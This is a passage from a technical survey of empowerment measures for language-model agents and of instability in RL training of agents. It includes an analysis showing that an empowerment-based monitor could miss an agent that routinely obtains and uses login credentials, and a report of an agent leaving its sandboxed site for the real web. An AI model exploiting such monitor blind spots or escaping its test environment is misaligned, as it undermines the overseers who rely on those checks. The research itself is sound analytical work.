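Asking a language model to estimate empowerment didn't work. Given a definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave estimates 10 to 25 times too high. The size of that gap means little, though, because the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10.

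Changes to the agent moved estimated empowerment and average reward in the same direction. Removing the instructions to reason before acting lowered empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three previous steps instead of none raised it from about 0.3 bits to 0.4 in Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the puzzle's capacity, as calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and earned lower rewards.

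### Websites and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Four language models tried tasks in four areas: the code-hosting site GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and that shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues compared each model's empowerment with its discounted reward, which is higher for faster solutions. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, but no clear relationship on the shop itself.

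They label these figures as rank correlations, but a rank correlation across four models without ties must be a multiple of 0.2. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, the published results give *linear* correlations of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83 in the three areas, which match the reported range. The rank correlations are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With so few models, the high figures arise mostly because GPT-4o had both the most empowerment and the highest discounted reward.

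The correlation also depends on the choice of reward. On Reddit and the administration pages, o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o but took longer. Using plain success rates as the reward lowers the linear correlations for these three models to about 0.2 and 0.3. All three are now old models and solved only 5% to 17% of the tasks in any area, so it is unclear whether the relationship would hold for agents that succeed most of the time.

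Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by calling tools. They then pooled all the results and compared EELMA with simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward.

| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
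| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| State coverage | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of attempt | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of distinct states | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA has the highest correlation in both columns and is the only measure clearly positive in both. This fits the argument that control is a better sign of ability than variety is. But neither 0.39 from 16 points nor 0.71 from six would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the share of distinct states correlates nearly as strongly on τ-bench.

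The results in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* suggest that Song and colleagues overstate their case when they write, in a plain-language summary of the paper, that empowerment "reliably predicts" how well agents perform in web browsing and customer service. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where the models passed 28% to 34%, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits. On the retail tasks, where they passed only 3% to 7%, it fell with model size. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. Their estimated empowerment was high because each call determined which error came back, even though these calls did not help the customer.

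On a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 attempts, it left the test site, most often for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but also describe it as confusion between the copy and the original. The outside pages increased the variety of places its actions could lead.

In the online shop, by contrast, agents had plenty of influence but lacked another ability. Many tasks there require reasoning about prices, which Song and colleagues suggest limited the agents more than navigation did. An agent could reach any product page and still report the wrong price range.

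### Logging in

Song and colleagues also looked for single actions with unusually high scores. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in with them. They call that page hidden, but the standard WebArena prompt printed in the paper includes its address. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, but failed all 20 attempts without that memory. GPT-4o-mini had the same one-step memory and failed all 182 attempts.

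Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference was clearest for passwords, at 0.154 bits against −0.112. Usernames showed a similar gap, but it wasn't statistically significant, with only 22 invalid usernames. EELMA's scores identified the moment when the agent gained access to a new part of the site, although nobody had defined passwords for EELMA or rewarded the agent for logging in.

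The negative scores are errors of estimation, since true information can't be below zero. And a high score doesn't directly measure how much the agent can do after logging in. For a given action, the score compares the futures that follow it with the futures that usually follow the same situation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_*}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}\right].$$

Typing a valid password scores well partly because the agent often typed an invalid one. An agent that always typed the right password would score close to zero, because its action would be no different from its usual behaviour. So a monitor built on these scores might miss an agent that routinely gains access.

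In all of these experiments, Song and colleagues used EELMA only to measure agents after they had acted, and they leave training agents with its estimates to future work. Fitting the estimator to hundreds of recordings of agents that weren't changing took about four hours on a single graphics processor. An agent in training changes with every update, so the estimator would have to keep learning alongside it.

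## Adding empowerment to the training objective

To use empowerment in training, a designer needs a way to estimate it and a place to add it. The table lists four options, with $\alpha$ as the weight on empowerment.

| Where empowerment enters | Formula | What it shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for empowered states | $r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)$ | The states the agent visits |
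| Bonus for influential actions | $r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\log_2\dfrac{q(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$ | The probabilities of its actions |
| Pre-training before any task | $\pi_0=\arg\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\big]$ | The policy that task training starts from |
| Choice among candidate actions | $a=\arg\max_{a_i}J(s,a_i)$, with $a_1,\dots,a_N$ drawn from $\pi$ | The action the agent finally takes |

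A reward for empowered states would go to the file agent whenever it had access to many folders, whatever it did there. The bonus for influential actions instead depends on a decoder $q$, which predicts the action from its result. In the earlier example of four equally likely tool calls, a folder listing raises the probability $q$ assigns to the call the agent made from ¼ to 1, so the agent receives a bonus of $\log_2 4=2$ bits. The error message raises it only to ½, which gives a bonus of 1 bit. The average bonus is 1.5 bits, the same as the effective empowerment calculated before.

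Pre-training uses empowerment as the only reward and drops it when the task begins. Choosing among candidate actions does not change the reward. The policy proposes several actions, and the agent chooses between them using a score $J$ for their influence.

### One equation for reward and influence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, added the bonus for influential actions to it:

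$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[w\,R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}+\gamma V^*(s')\Big]\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $w$ is its weight. The bonus covers only the next step, but it accumulates over time, so the agent also gains by moving to places where its later actions will have distinct results. In a 16-by-16 grid with no task reward, open areas had the highest values, and corners and dead ends had the lowest.

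The equation is hard to solve because the best policy depends on the decoder and the best decoder depends on the policy. Leibfried and colleagues solve it with two nested loops:

1. Start with a value of zero for every state.
2. In each state, alternate between fitting the decoder to the policy and improving the policy against the decoder, until both settle. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with rewards and future values added.
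3. Update the values and repeat.

They proved that the values have exactly one solution and that each repetition multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. In their grid, which had nine actions, a top reward of 2 and $\gamma=0.95$, their formula guarantees an error below 0.01 after 163 repetitions if both weights are 0.5. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculations, so it doesn't show that a neural network trained on samples would also converge.

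Several familiar methods are special cases of this equation. With $\alpha=0$, it is the ordinary Bellman equation. If the decoder gives every action the same probability regardless of the result, the bonus becomes an entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

The difference shows up when several actions have the same result. Suppose the file agent makes just one of its four tool calls, and listing the right folder earns a reward of 1. With $w=1$ and information in nats, the best policy has these probabilities:

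| Weight $\alpha$ | Right folder, empowerment bonus | Error message, empowerment bonus | Right folder, entropy bonus | Error message, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 11% | 71% | 19% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% | 48% | 35% |
| 10 | 36% | 32% | 27% | 49% |

With the entropy bonus, the error message is twice as likely as the wrong folder, because two different typing mistakes lead to the error. With the empowerment bonus, the two outcomes are equally likely. A larger weight on either bonus makes the agent explore more and succeed less often.

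Leibfried and colleagues then tested two neural-network algorithms on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Empowered actor-critic* uses the bonus for influential actions. *Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* trains a second policy for empowerment alone and rewards the main agent for reaching states where that second policy has a lot of influence. The main agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that already includes an entropy bonus.

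Over ten runs per task, both algorithms learned faster at first than SAC, PPO and the older method DDPG on three pendulum tasks. The gains were less consistent on harder tasks. Empowered actor-critic had a much better start with the Ant, a four-legged robot, and the reward for empowered states helped SAC with the one-legged Hopper and a humanoid. Empowered actor-critic ended ahead of PPO and DDPG on every task except the Hopper, but it didn't consistently beat SAC, and adding the state reward to SAC didn't always help.

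The researchers weren't surprised, since a task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment. In one of their grids, the goal had low empowerment because reaching it ended the episode.

These experiments reveal little about stability. The main graphs show the best average reward so far, which can never fall, so they would not show a collapse. The paper also graphs the raw rewards but draws no conclusions about stability from them.

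### Choosing which variables count

Leibfried and colleagues counted influence over the robot's whole state. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, counted only influence over one object:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{obj}}_h(s)=\max_{p(a^h)}I(A^h;O_h\mid s),$$

where $O_h$ is the state of the object after $h$ actions.

In their 10-by-10 grid, an agent has to move a can to a waste bin. It can push the can with its body or first fetch a picker, a tool that holds the can. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the can reaches the bin. The shortest solution takes 15 steps and uses the picker, but the agent gets no reward for fetching the picker. The researchers trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a critic, and averaged the results over ten runs.

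| Bonus added to the task reward | Episodes needed to learn the task | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,438 | 3,462 |
| Influence over the whole state, 5 steps ahead | 31,003 | 3,803 |
| Influence over the can, 6 steps ahead | 28,841 | 2,420 |

Both bonuses clearly helped. The gap between them is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The horizon has to be long enough for the bonus to lead the agent to the tool. With a one-step horizon, the agent can influence the can only when standing next to it, so the bonus would draw the agent to the can before it had the picker. A six-step horizon leaves enough time to fetch the picker and use it. At that horizon, object empowerment in the published map reaches 4.3 bits next to the picker and 3.6 bits next to the can.

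In a second grid, the agent started with either the picker or a broom, which pushes the can but cannot hold it. Averaged over all states, three-step influence over the can was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with neither. The agent also learned faster with the picker, needing 15,555 episodes without a bonus, compared with 52,872 with the broom. An object empowerment bonus cut these counts by 25% and 29%, respectively.

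Influence over the whole state is a poor way to compare the two tools. It is the same for both one step ahead, and over longer horizons it can be higher for the broom, because the agent can leave the can behind and move the broom elsewhere. This creates more possible arrangements without giving the agent more influence over the can.

In *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extended the idea to worlds with several tools and objects. They calculated each tool's average influence over the objects in the task and used the most influential tool's object empowerment as the bonus. Averaged over ten runs, PPO learned faster with the bonus in all three tasks. One task was to destroy a boulder and a door. PPO alone often learned to destroy only one, while the agent with the bonus reached a higher final score.

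Another task has a boulder behind a locked door. A key or an axe gives the agent some indirect influence over the boulder at a horizon of seven steps or more, because the agent can use either tool to get through the door and then push the boulder. Each tool gives 1 bit of influence over the closed door. Once the door is open, the key still gives 1 bit because the agent can close the door again, but the axe gives 0 bits because it has destroyed the door.

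The designers gave these agents a lot of help by telling them which objects mattered and calculating the bonus from the exact rules of the game. In a tree-chopping task, for example, the bonus marked the location of the axe before the agent had used it. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't compare object empowerment with novelty or curiosity bonuses, so a different bonus might have worked equally well.

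### Setting the weight

A small $\alpha$ keeps the agent focused on the task, while a very large one can make it ignore the task. In the tree-chopping task, for example, an agent standing next to the tree with the axe has 1 bit of influence over the tree, since it can chop it down or leave it standing. Chopping earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, so if $\alpha$ is large, the agent can collect more by leaving the tree standing and continuing to receive the bonus.

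With a discount factor of, say, 0.99, standing there forever is worth $\alpha/(1-0.99)=100\alpha$, so the agent should chop the tree only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.01. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.0009, which makes standing there worth 0.09. In the task with the can and the picker, the weight was 0.07. Here, that weight would make standing there worth 7, and the best policy would never chop the tree.

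The larger weight was safe in the task with the can because the agent received a penalty of 1 at every step. Influence over the can reached 4.3 bits in the published map, which gives a bonus of 0.3 per step, so the agent still lost more reward by delaying than it gained. The right weight therefore depends on the sizes of the task reward and the bonus, and on whether success ends the episode.

Leibfried and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the empowerment term by 0.1, values they chose after testing on two of the robot tasks. They also capped the size of the state reward. For future work, they suggest changing the balance during training, so that an agent could explore early on and stop giving up task reward for influence once it had found a good solution.

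### Empowerment before the task

Pre-training avoids this conflict because the empowerment reward is gone by the time the task begins. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, used a reward that combines many horizons:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

Here $T$ is the episode length and $\lambda$, set to 0.95, gives less weight to longer horizons. The sum breaks the tie between cells at long horizons because it also includes shorter ones. In the 5-by-5 grid, the centre has more empowerment than the corner at shorter horizons, so its discounted empowerment is 3.9 bits higher.

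Schneider and colleagues calculated this value for every cell of a larger grid and trained a policy to seek cells with high values. They then replaced the reward with one for reaching a goal and continued training from the same weights. For comparison, they also pre-trained a policy to transmit as much information as possible from its current position, which is closer to maximising effective empowerment.

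With REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient algorithm, both policies learned to reach goals faster than an untrained one, and the policy that sought empowered cells was the faster. Performance depended on the horizon when the researchers used a single one, but it hardly depended on $\lambda$. Pre-training with a five-step horizon also helped REINFORCE in a version of the grid where the agent sometimes moved sideways.

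The benefit varied between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Effect of pre-training with discounted empowerment |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Much faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | No clear improvement |
| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Somewhat faster learning and a better final result |

The researchers fine-tuned the REINFORCE and actor-critic policies separately on every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm. The PPO and DQN agents had to learn from images, with a new random goal in each episode.

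Schneider and colleagues suppose that empowerment stabilises learning by reducing its variance, and that PPO gains little because it already reduces variance well. But they didn't measure variance, and the difference in inputs and goals could also explain why PPO gained less. DQN doesn't fit their explanation well, since they say it also reduces variance strongly, yet it reached a better final result.

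A simpler explanation for the faster learning is that empowered cells tend to be central, so a policy that heads for them starts out closer to most goals. Testing favours such a policy when every goal counts equally. If all the goals were in one corner, heading for central cells could easily slow learning instead.

### Picking the most influential candidate

*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) points out that reward bonuses take effect slowly. If a designer changes the bonus's weight, the agent has to relearn its value estimates before it behaves differently. Kobayashi's alternative is based on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model produces several answers and a scoring rule picks one.

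In Kobayashi's version, a SAC policy proposes 256 actions. Two learned models predict what will happen next, one with knowledge of the action and one without. If $s'$ is the predicted result of action $a$, its score is

$$J(s,a)=\ln\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}+\frac{p(s'\mid s)}{p(s'\mid s,a)}-1 .$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the action makes its result, and the other terms keep the score from going below zero. An action that makes its result four times as likely scores 0.64, and one that doesn't change the likelihood scores 0.

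Always picking the highest score can push exploration too far, so Kobayashi added an adjustable parameter, written here as $\kappa$. The probability of choosing candidate $i$ is

$$P_i=\Big[1+\kappa\Big(\frac{J_i}{\bar J}-\nu\Big)\Big]_+^{1/\kappa},$$

where $\bar J$ is the average score, $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Suppose there are three candidates, with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 2.25 times the average.

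| $\kappa$ | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| 0 (the limit, an ordinary softmax) | 10% | 13% | 76% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A very negative $\kappa$ effectively removes the influence of the scores, and a very large $\kappa$ means the top candidate is always selected. Dividing by the average score matters because the typical size of $J$ varies from state to state.

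Kobayashi tested the rule on two simple tasks with 50 runs per setting. As $\kappa$ rose, performance fell in the task where the agent had to keep an initially upright pole from falling, but improved in the task where it had to find a goal from a random starting point.

Agents that seek potential empowerment learn to balance pendulums. The result with the pole may differ because $J$ scores actions rather than states. A hard push probably has a more distinctive effect than the gentle correction that keeps the pole upright, so the rule would tend to favour the push.

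On three harder tasks, Kobayashi drew a new $\kappa$ between −2 and 2 for each episode and ran each method eight times. Varying $\kappa$ this way worked best for a running cheetah. For a two-legged walker, it came second to always choosing the top score. For a four-legged robot, ignoring the scores gave the best final result, although varying $\kappa$ led to faster learning at first. A fixed $\kappa$ of 0 did poorly overall, so a constant compromise was worse than alternating between exploration and the task.

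Kobayashi used this rule only to collect experience during training, although designers could also use it afterward. The finished agents acted without it, so any improvement came from better data. The method requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, so it works with SAC but not with PPO in its usual form.

### Using skills to find empowered states

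The methods so far either calculate empowerment exactly in a small grid or consider the result of one action at a time. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues introduced a method called SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment) that looks many steps ahead in larger worlds. SEE trains two policies. A *skill policy* tries different behaviours from a state to estimate how empowered the agent is there, while a *seeker policy* learns to reach states where that estimate is high. Each round of training has five steps:

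1. The seeker acts for 100 steps and ends in some state $s_0$.
2. The agent draws a random skill code $z$, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode. This is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A classifier learns to identify the code from $s_0$ and a later state, using InfoNCE.
4. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier can identify its code.
5. The seeker's reward is the skill policy's expected reward, averaged over eight random codes.

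If $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct code and $p$ is its probability before seeing the result, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(s_0)=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log\frac{q(z_i\mid s_0,s_{t+1})}{p(z_i)}\Big].$$

On average, this is no higher than the true potential empowerment, provided the agent predicts its rewards accurately. Ji and colleagues proved that the skills' effective empowerment never falls from one round to the next if the classifier is perfect and the policy improves exactly. They acknowledge that neither condition holds with neural networks.

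The largest test was in Crafter, where the agent received no task reward. After a billion steps, it consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic rewards.

SEE had two advantages in this comparison. It measured empowerment over the agent's inventory, and many achievements involve collecting or making items that go there. It also used 0.9 uncounted simulated steps to train the classifier for every counted step, so a run reported as one billion steps used about 1.9 billion.

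The agents gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables and made tools such as wooden swords. Early in training, they also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Ji and colleagues call these structures houses and show examples from all five runs, but they selected the examples and didn't measure how often agents built houses or how much protection the houses gave. The agents' ability to dodge and kill enemies is easier to connect to empowerment.

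In the robot experiments, behaviour depended heavily on which variables were used to measure empowerment. In a closed arena with an Ant and a ball, using all 42 variables describing both led the seeker to walk to the centre, and the skills spread out from there. When only the ball's position was used, the seeker walked to the ball and the skills kicked it in different directions. A third task placed a robot gripper in an environment with three blocks in a corner and used only the blocks' positions. The seeker moved the gripper behind the blocks, and the skills knocked them away.

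Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method did much worse on these tasks. Latent-GCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent should have less control over it. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, with huge estimates at the start of training. But Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for both methods, so some of the gap may come from their adaptations.

### What destabilised SEE

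Ji and colleagues changed the parts of SEE one at a time to test which were necessary. Their experiments show what can make learning from an empowerment estimate go wrong, but because none included a task reward, they can't show whether an empowerment bonus would make learning a task more stable.

In one variant, the skill policy always began at the start of an episode rather than where the seeker had stopped. The agent still learned useful skills there, but the seeker no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or the blocks. This is probably because the agent had never tried its skills in the places whose empowerment it needed to estimate.

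*How flexible the classifier is.* SEE's classifier uses a network $\phi$ that turns each state into a list of numbers, and scores a code by

$$f(s_0,s_+,z)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,z^\top\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $s_+$ is the later state and $\tau$ is a constant. An agent gets a high score by moving consistently in the direction given by its code. The more flexible classifier that the policies learned to exploit could combine the two states in any way. With it, the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 cells during training, compared with 539 for the original. When all 42 variables counted, the flexible classifier's estimate of empowerment was higher even though the robot behaved worse. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, but a rising score is clearly not enough to show that training is going well.

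Empowerment is defined for a given starting state, but in the robot tasks a classifier trained on exactly that definition tended to memorise the starting states. The standard version of SEE avoids this by treating many points along each path as possible starting states, which gives the classifier more varied examples.

In Crafter, the same fix made the empowerment estimate collapse, although the agent still unlocked many achievements. Ji and colleagues kept the original definition there and had the agent try new skills from copies of states it had reached. These trials account for the extra 0.9 steps.

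To keep the robots from encoding information in tiny joint movements, Ji and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's input states. But when all 42 variables counted, the classifier that kept the original definition still rewarded small, meaningless movements. It worked much better when only the positions of the ball or the blocks counted.

The classifier's raw scores must be normalised to give a valid lower bound on empowerment, but normalising them discourages exploration. In Crafter, an agent trained on raw scores reached more than 9 achievements, the best result of all, although its reward was related to empowerment but not a valid estimate of it. An agent trained on normalised scores throughout reached far fewer. SEE starts with raw scores and phases in the normalisation between 30% and 80% of the way through training.

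## Why training language model agents becomes unstable

Training can also make a language model agent worse when its only reward is for completing the task. *Policy instability* is an abrupt or lasting decline in performance, visible in the agent's reward, entropy, gradients or distance from a reference policy. Researchers have described four main failures. Entropy falls in some and rises in others, so a fix for one can cause another.

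| Failure | What happens to the agent | Signs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | It settles into a few habits and stops trying alternatives | Entropy falls, and attempts at the same task all earn the same reward |
| Entropy explosion or oscillation | Its output becomes erratic, with repeated sentences and invented details | Entropy jumps, sometimes in cycles |
| Sudden drift | A few updates carry it far from the reference policy | KL divergence and gradients spike |
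| Template collapse | Its reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the task | Entropy looks normal |

Most of the experiments used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current agents, so the exact step counts probably won't carry over.

### Entropy collapse

Policy-gradient training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever worked. The agent then tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set of habits. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed and successful runs, describes this loop in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent's average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 training steps, roughly equivalent to going from 95/5 to 99/1 odds in a choice between two options. The run didn't crash, but the agent's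 attempts became so alike that it could learn little from comparing them. A coding agent's entropy fell much faster, from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the agent ended up writing outputs of about four tokens.

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) studied the same failure in controlled tasks, mostly with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. In one, a gambling task called Bandit, the model chooses between two professions with different hidden payoffs. Early in training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what each profession's name might suggest, but later it repeated fixed phrases. The researchers call this the *Echo Trap* because the model keeps training on its own output.

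The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often fell before performance did. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120 and the gradients spiked at step 170. Training was unlikely to recover after such a spike. In Sokoban, however, spread and reward collapsed together near step 10, so there was no warning. The spread also shrinks when an agent succeeds every time, so a small spread doesn't always mean that training is failing.

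Low entropy is equally ambiguous. An agent that has learned a task should be less uncertain, and *RAGEN* describes a steady decline in entropy as normal during effective learning. In another of Verma's experiments, changing the algorithm roughly quadrupled accuracy, with lower entropy.

### Entropy that erupts or swings

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy for collapse, and Verma tried it in two versions of the search agent. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, while a large one made the agent so random that its output became incoherent. Verma concludes that no constant bonus is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. This seems too strong, since Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, used a constant bonus in ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments, and the agent reached a success rate of 50% to 60%, compared with about 40% for ordinary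 PPO.

Updates for task reward can also make entropy rise sharply. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) used GRPO and GiGPO, a variant for agents, to train agents on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). Entropy first fell as the agents learned to write valid commands. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again, whereas in single-turn reasoning tasks it usually falls and stays low.

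Their explanation starts from how similar an agent's attempts are. Two searches for a spreadsheet may differ only in the last folder, so an update that makes the failed search less likely can also make the successful one less likely. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of attempt $i$, $A_j$ the advantage of attempt $j$, and $c_j$ the average overlap between the gradient of attempt $j$ and the gradients of the whole group of $G$ attempts. Then a small update changes the average log-probability by

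$$\frac1G\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\;\propto\;\sum_j A_j\,c_j .$$

With one success and three failures, the success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all the overlaps are equal, the sum of the advantages weighted by overlap is zero. If each failure has an overlap of 2 and the success has an overlap of 1, the sum is −1.73, so the agent's attempts become less likely on average, perhaps including the successful one.

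Probability then moves from common, well-formed responses to rarer ones, and entropy rises. The more varied attempts overlap less, which lets the correct ones recover. As the agent settles on the correct ones, its attempts become similar again and the cycle restarts.

The measurements fit this account. Just before one eruption, failed attempts overlapped much more with the rest of their group than afterwards. The probability of valid attempts also fell during training. The measurements don't prove that overlap causes every eruption, but a remedy based on the idea also worked when the researchers tested it.

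Eruptions can do lasting damage. Li and colleagues examined 1,024 attempts at each of several points in training and found that, during eruptions, agents more often repeated sentences and chose product features that weren't on the page. If an attempt with these errors still ends in a correct purchase, it earns a reward, and training reinforces the errors along with the purchase. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter model, reward fell to zero after an eruption.

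### Sudden drift

Some choices move the policy much more than others. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, show that the expected squared size of the gradient with respect to these scores $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\|\nabla_z\log\pi(a)\|^2\big]=1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2 .$$

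This is 0.5 for a 50/50 choice and 0.02 for a 99/1 choice, which is 25 times smaller. An uncertain detour can therefore change the policy more than a confident and correct decision when every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. However, the formula applies to the scores, and the effect on the model's weights also depends on the rest of the network.

The paper's evidence for instability comes from one pair of runs with a 32-billion-parameter search agent. The baseline run used DAPO, a version of GRPO that selects more informative attempts and lets probabilities rise further in one update. Its KL loss became highly erratic after about 240 steps. The other run made smaller updates for uncertain steps, and its KL loss stayed low throughout. The final scores come from step 220, before the baseline's KL loss became erratic, so avoiding the instability doesn't explain the improvement in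 those scores.

A penalty on the agent's responses may also miss part of the drift. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how the probabilities a model assigns to its prompts change while it learns mathematics. With GRPO and the usual KL penalty, the divergence was only 0.06 for responses but reached 0.97 for prompts. The set of training prompts stayed the same, so the divergence on prompts came from changes in the model that the usual penalty didn't control.

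### Long tasks with one final reward

Suppose an agent makes the right choice on 90% of its turns, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. It completes 59% of five-turn tasks but only 4% of thirty-turn tasks. If it attempts each thirty-turn task 16 times, all 16 attempts fail on about half of the tasks, which leaves nothing to learn from on those tasks. Even a success doesn't show which of the thirty choices mattered.

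Xu and colleagues add that the same model weights control every turn, so designers can't easily make an agent explore early and commit later. They tried using a larger entropy bonus on early turns. In one place, they report that this barely changed entropy on early or late turns, which would support their explanation. Elsewhere, they report that entropy on late turns fell too fast, which would mean that the change did affect turns differently. Shared weights are a plausible cause of the swings they saw, but this experiment doesn't show whether they are the cause.

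They also prove that, in the worst case, the total deviation of entropy from its target grows with the square of the number of turns, because an odd choice on one turn becomes part of the model's input on the next. If entropy stays within fixed limits, the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. For a ten-turn task, the worst-case total is 5.5 times as large without these limits as with them.

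Sparse reward can erode reasoning too. In *RAGEN*, the average length of the model's reasoning in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A success earns the same reward whether the agent planned it or reached it by chance, so training does little to preserve planning. The loss may not have mattered much in Sokoban. Agents trained without explicit reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for agents that reasoned, and the agents without reasoning did better when the researchers changed the puzzle's symbols.

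A task having many turns is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to collapse. Training collapsed on Bandit, which takes only one turn, but went well on WebShop, which takes several. The researchers attribute the success on WebShop to the model doing well from the start, which gave it plenty of rewards to learn from.

### Template collapse

An agent may produce many different passages of reasoning that would fit any task equally well. "Let me look at the options carefully" and "I should consider each possibility" are different sentences, but neither tells you whether the agent is looking for a spreadsheet or booking a flight. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. If $X$ is everything the model has read before it reasons and $Z$ is its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

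$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. The entropy that researchers usually monitor is the second part. (The first part isn't empowerment, which concerns actions and later states.)

Take four equally likely tasks and a model that reasons in one of the ways below, choosing evenly whenever it has two passages available.

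| Reasoning | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages specific to each task | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The same two passages for every task (template collapse) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One passage specific to each task | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The same passage for every task | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A monitor that tracks only $H(Z\mid X)$ can't distinguish the first two rows. It would also flag the third row, where the model is consistent but still responds to the task.

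To estimate the mutual information, the researchers use a batch of $P$ tasks with $G$ passages of reasoning for each. The model calculates how likely each passage would be under every task in the batch, and they compare the passage's probability under its own task with its average probability:

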